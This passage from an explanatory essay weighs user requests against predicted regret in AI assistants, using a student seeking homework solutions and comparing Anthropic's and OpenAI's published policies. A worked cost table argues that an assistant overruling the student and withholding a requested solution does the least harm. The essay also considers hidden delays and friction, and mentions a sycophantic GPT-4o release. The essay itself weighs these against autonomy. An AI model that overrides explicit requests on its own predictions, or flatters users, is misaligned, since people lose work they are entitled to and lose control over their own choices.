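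The model doesn't determine which preference changes are bad. If the example involved piano practice, which a child may dislike at first and love later, instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers would describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues note that reframing a case this way can make the influence seem desirable. The reward functions also don't directly score changes in the person's mind, so the model can't easily represent a student's wish to become someone who enjoys maths.

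Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which of those wishes count. An assistant might do acceptably well too. But what counts as acceptable is a matter of judgment, and at present the companies that build assistants mostly decide it.

### What the companies' written policies ask for

Anthropic's constitution from January 2026 lists five things for Claude to attend to when someone gives it a task.

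| Consideration | What it covers | Applied to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What the person is asking for | The full solution |
| Final goals | The aim behind the request | Passing the exam, perhaps |
| Background standards | Unstated requirements | The method taught in class |
| Autonomy | Their right to decide about their own life | Whether to study or sleep |
| Well-being | Their long-term flourishing | Practice, rest and less stress |

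Askell and colleagues give no formula for combining these. They prefer judgment to strict rules in most cases, though they acknowledge that judgment is less predictable and harder to check. They tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. On well-being, they draw on common human wisdom, which regards flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. They say that refusing to help is never automatically safe.

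OpenAI relies more on ranked instructions. Its March explanation describes hard rules, mostly about serious harm, that nobody using the model can override, and defaults that people can change. Users can change some defaults, such as tone, by how they write, but must explicitly ask to change others, such as truthfulness. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking the user to justify the business.

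In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised this policy around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style would depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

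The new version of the Model Spec deals directly with regret. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises both models that optimise for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. In the passage's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also use a person's history without letting it override the details of a request.

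The two policies probably lead to similar behaviour in the student's case. The assistant can mention the exam or offer a hint, but it should normally provide the solution if the student still wants it. Anthropic's policy gives Claude more reason to push back if the student has said they want to improve, but doesn't specify how hard Claude should push. Neither policy sets out how likely regret must be before the assistant speaks up, or how many evenings in a row it may do so. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

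A written policy also doesn't show how a model behaves. OpenAI's policy already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI wrote in March that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", partly because training lags behind changes to the policy, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. OpenAI has published test scenarios to measure how closely its models follow the policy, but passing a scenario about an angry email wouldn't show what a model does after months of helping someone with homework.

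### When is a question worth asking?

Both policies allow the assistant to check with the student first. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Write p for the chance that the student would regret getting the solution, L for what they would lose in that case, and c for the cost of the interruption. If a question would prevent the loss, the assistant should ask when

p × L > c

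Suppose that if the student regrets getting the solution, they need 30 minutes of extra revision later, and that being asked a question is as bad for them as losing one minute, counting both time and annoyance. The assistant should then ask whenever the chance of regret is above 1/30, or about 3%, though this threshold will vary from evening to evening.

| Tonight's problem | p | L (minutes) | p × L | c (minutes) | Result |
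|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a new method | 30% | 30 | 9 | 1 | Ask |
| It repeats a method the student has mastered | 10% | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | Give the solution |
| It uses a new method, but the student answered the same question on each of the last three nights | 10% | 30 | 3 | 4 | Give the solution |

In the last row, the student's earlier answers have made regret less likely, and the repeated question has become more irritating.

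The assistant can't infer the chance of regret, p, from the student's past choices alone. The student asked for hints on sixteen evenings out of twenty, but that doesn't make p 80%, because a solution may have been the better choice on the four evenings when they asked for one. The number of those four solutions they later regretted is more relevant, but four cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

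Asking also has to change the student's mind to prevent the loss. If it dissuades only one in four of the students who would regret getting the solution, it prevents a quarter as much loss, and the threshold for asking rises from 3% to about 13%.

So far, an assistant that overestimates p merely asks too many questions. The danger increases if it can skip the question and give hints. Suppose that this costs the student 20 minutes whenever the solution really was the better choice, and that a question would always reveal which they need. Giving hints without asking then costs

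(1 − p) × 20

minutes on average, which is less than the one-minute question only if p is above 95%.

Now suppose the assistant puts the probability of regret at 97% when it is really 60%. It expects to waste an average of 0.6 minutes by giving hints without asking, but it wastes 8. On two evenings out of five, it withholds a solution that the student wouldn't have regretted getting. It may never discover the error, because a student who didn't get the solution can't report being glad of it. Models predict individual preferences poorly, so 97% confidence about regret will rarely be justified.

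Better estimates don't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the assistant knows p is 60%, and that a question dissuades only one in four of the students who would regret getting the solution. The assistant's options then have the following losses.

| What the assistant does | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Gives the solution at once | 0.6 × 30 = 18 |
| Asks, then does what the student says | 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 × 30 = 14.5 |
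| Gives hints without asking | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

Overruling the student does the least harm, although the estimate is correct. Asking first doesn't change this, because the student's confirmation that they want the solution lowers the chance of regret only from 60% to 53%. Most people who will regret getting the solution also say they want it.

Expected regret alone therefore can't justify a rule that the assistant should ask and then comply. The rule also needs the principle that the student's answer is final. People can defend that principle because they value autonomy, or because they don't trust a company to choose the numbers. A company that cared only about exam marks, for example, could set L at 300 minutes and question nearly every request. In this example the student loses an average of 6.5 minutes an evening under the principle. Many people would accept that loss in order to decide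 about their own homework, but the loss would be much larger if the request were to empty a savings account.

### Defaults, limits and friction

One compromise is to let stable preferences set the default and let explicit requests override it. A student who usually wants hints would get a hint after typing "help with question 7" and the solution after typing "give me the full solution". If the assistant guesses wrong, the student loses only the time it takes to send another message. OpenAI similarly distinguishes defaults that can change implicitly from those that need an explicit instruction, and ChatGPT's study mode already lets students turn hints on and off.

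Defaults can still have large effects, as the retirement savings plans showed, so it matters who chooses them. A default of giving hints, based on the student's own history, is easier to justify than one a company picked for everybody. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults, labels and screen layout can steer people even when a mode is optional, and they want auditors to examine these too. A default also can't protect the student from an impulse strong enough to produce an explicit request, as happens on Thursday nights.

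People can protect themselves against such impulses by setting limits in advance. On Sunday, the student could write "after ten o'clock, don't give me full solutions even if I ask." This instruction is far better evidence of what the student wants than an inferred preference, because the student foresaw the situation and said what to do. An assistant that follows it isn't relying on a company's theory about students.

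But the student's request at eleven on Thursday is also an instruction, and it isn't obvious that Sunday's instruction should override it. Carroll and colleagues leave the same question open in Alice's case. Circumstances can change in ways people didn't foresee when they gave the earlier instruction. Alice may be stuck at a motorway service station where every meal is unhealthy, or the student may have learned that the exam is cancelled. Like an assistant that maximises initial reward, one that always obeyed the first instruction would hold people to plans they have good reason to drop.

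A delay can reduce this problem. The student could cancel the limit at any time, but the change would take effect the next morning. The limit set on Sunday would then hold through a bad Thursday night without binding the student for the rest of the term. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment kept phone limits with a similar delay, which is good evidence that many want this kind of control over social media. It is less certain that they want it from an assistant, because an assistant does more useful work and a refusal at the wrong moment could do more harm.

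The assistant should also agree on any exceptions with the student when the student sets the limit. If the student says "unless the exam is off", the assistant can check on Thursday whether the exam is off, without judging whether the student is making excuses. The student can still easily escape even a well-written limit by opening another chatbot that has no record of it, which makes the limit less effective but also reduces the danger of a badly chosen one.

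Friction is milder because the student still gets the solution. The assistant could first wait a minute or ask for one line of the student's own working. A student who badly needs the solution will put up with this, while one who asked out of habit may try the hint.

Friction favors people who are patient or want something badly, whether or not they have a good reason. At eleven at night, an impulse can be very strong, and a student with a good reason may be too tired to type a line of algebra. On the French website compar:IA, slower answers led visitors to ask fewer follow-up questions, but nobody knows whether the questions they dropped were the least worth asking. Asking the student for a line of working is probably better than simply delaying the answer, because it gives them some practice and shows the assistant where they are stuck.

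Anderson and colleagues would increase the pressure gradually. If a user keeps asking for reassurance, the assistant could first slow down, then name the pattern and ask whether they want a different mode, and only later make stronger suggestions. They warn that people may resist heavy-handed guidance. Deliberate delays are harder to defend when they are hidden, because a student who doesn't know about them can't object to them or turn them off. If the assistant says "you asked me to make this harder after ten", the student can at least change the setting the next day.
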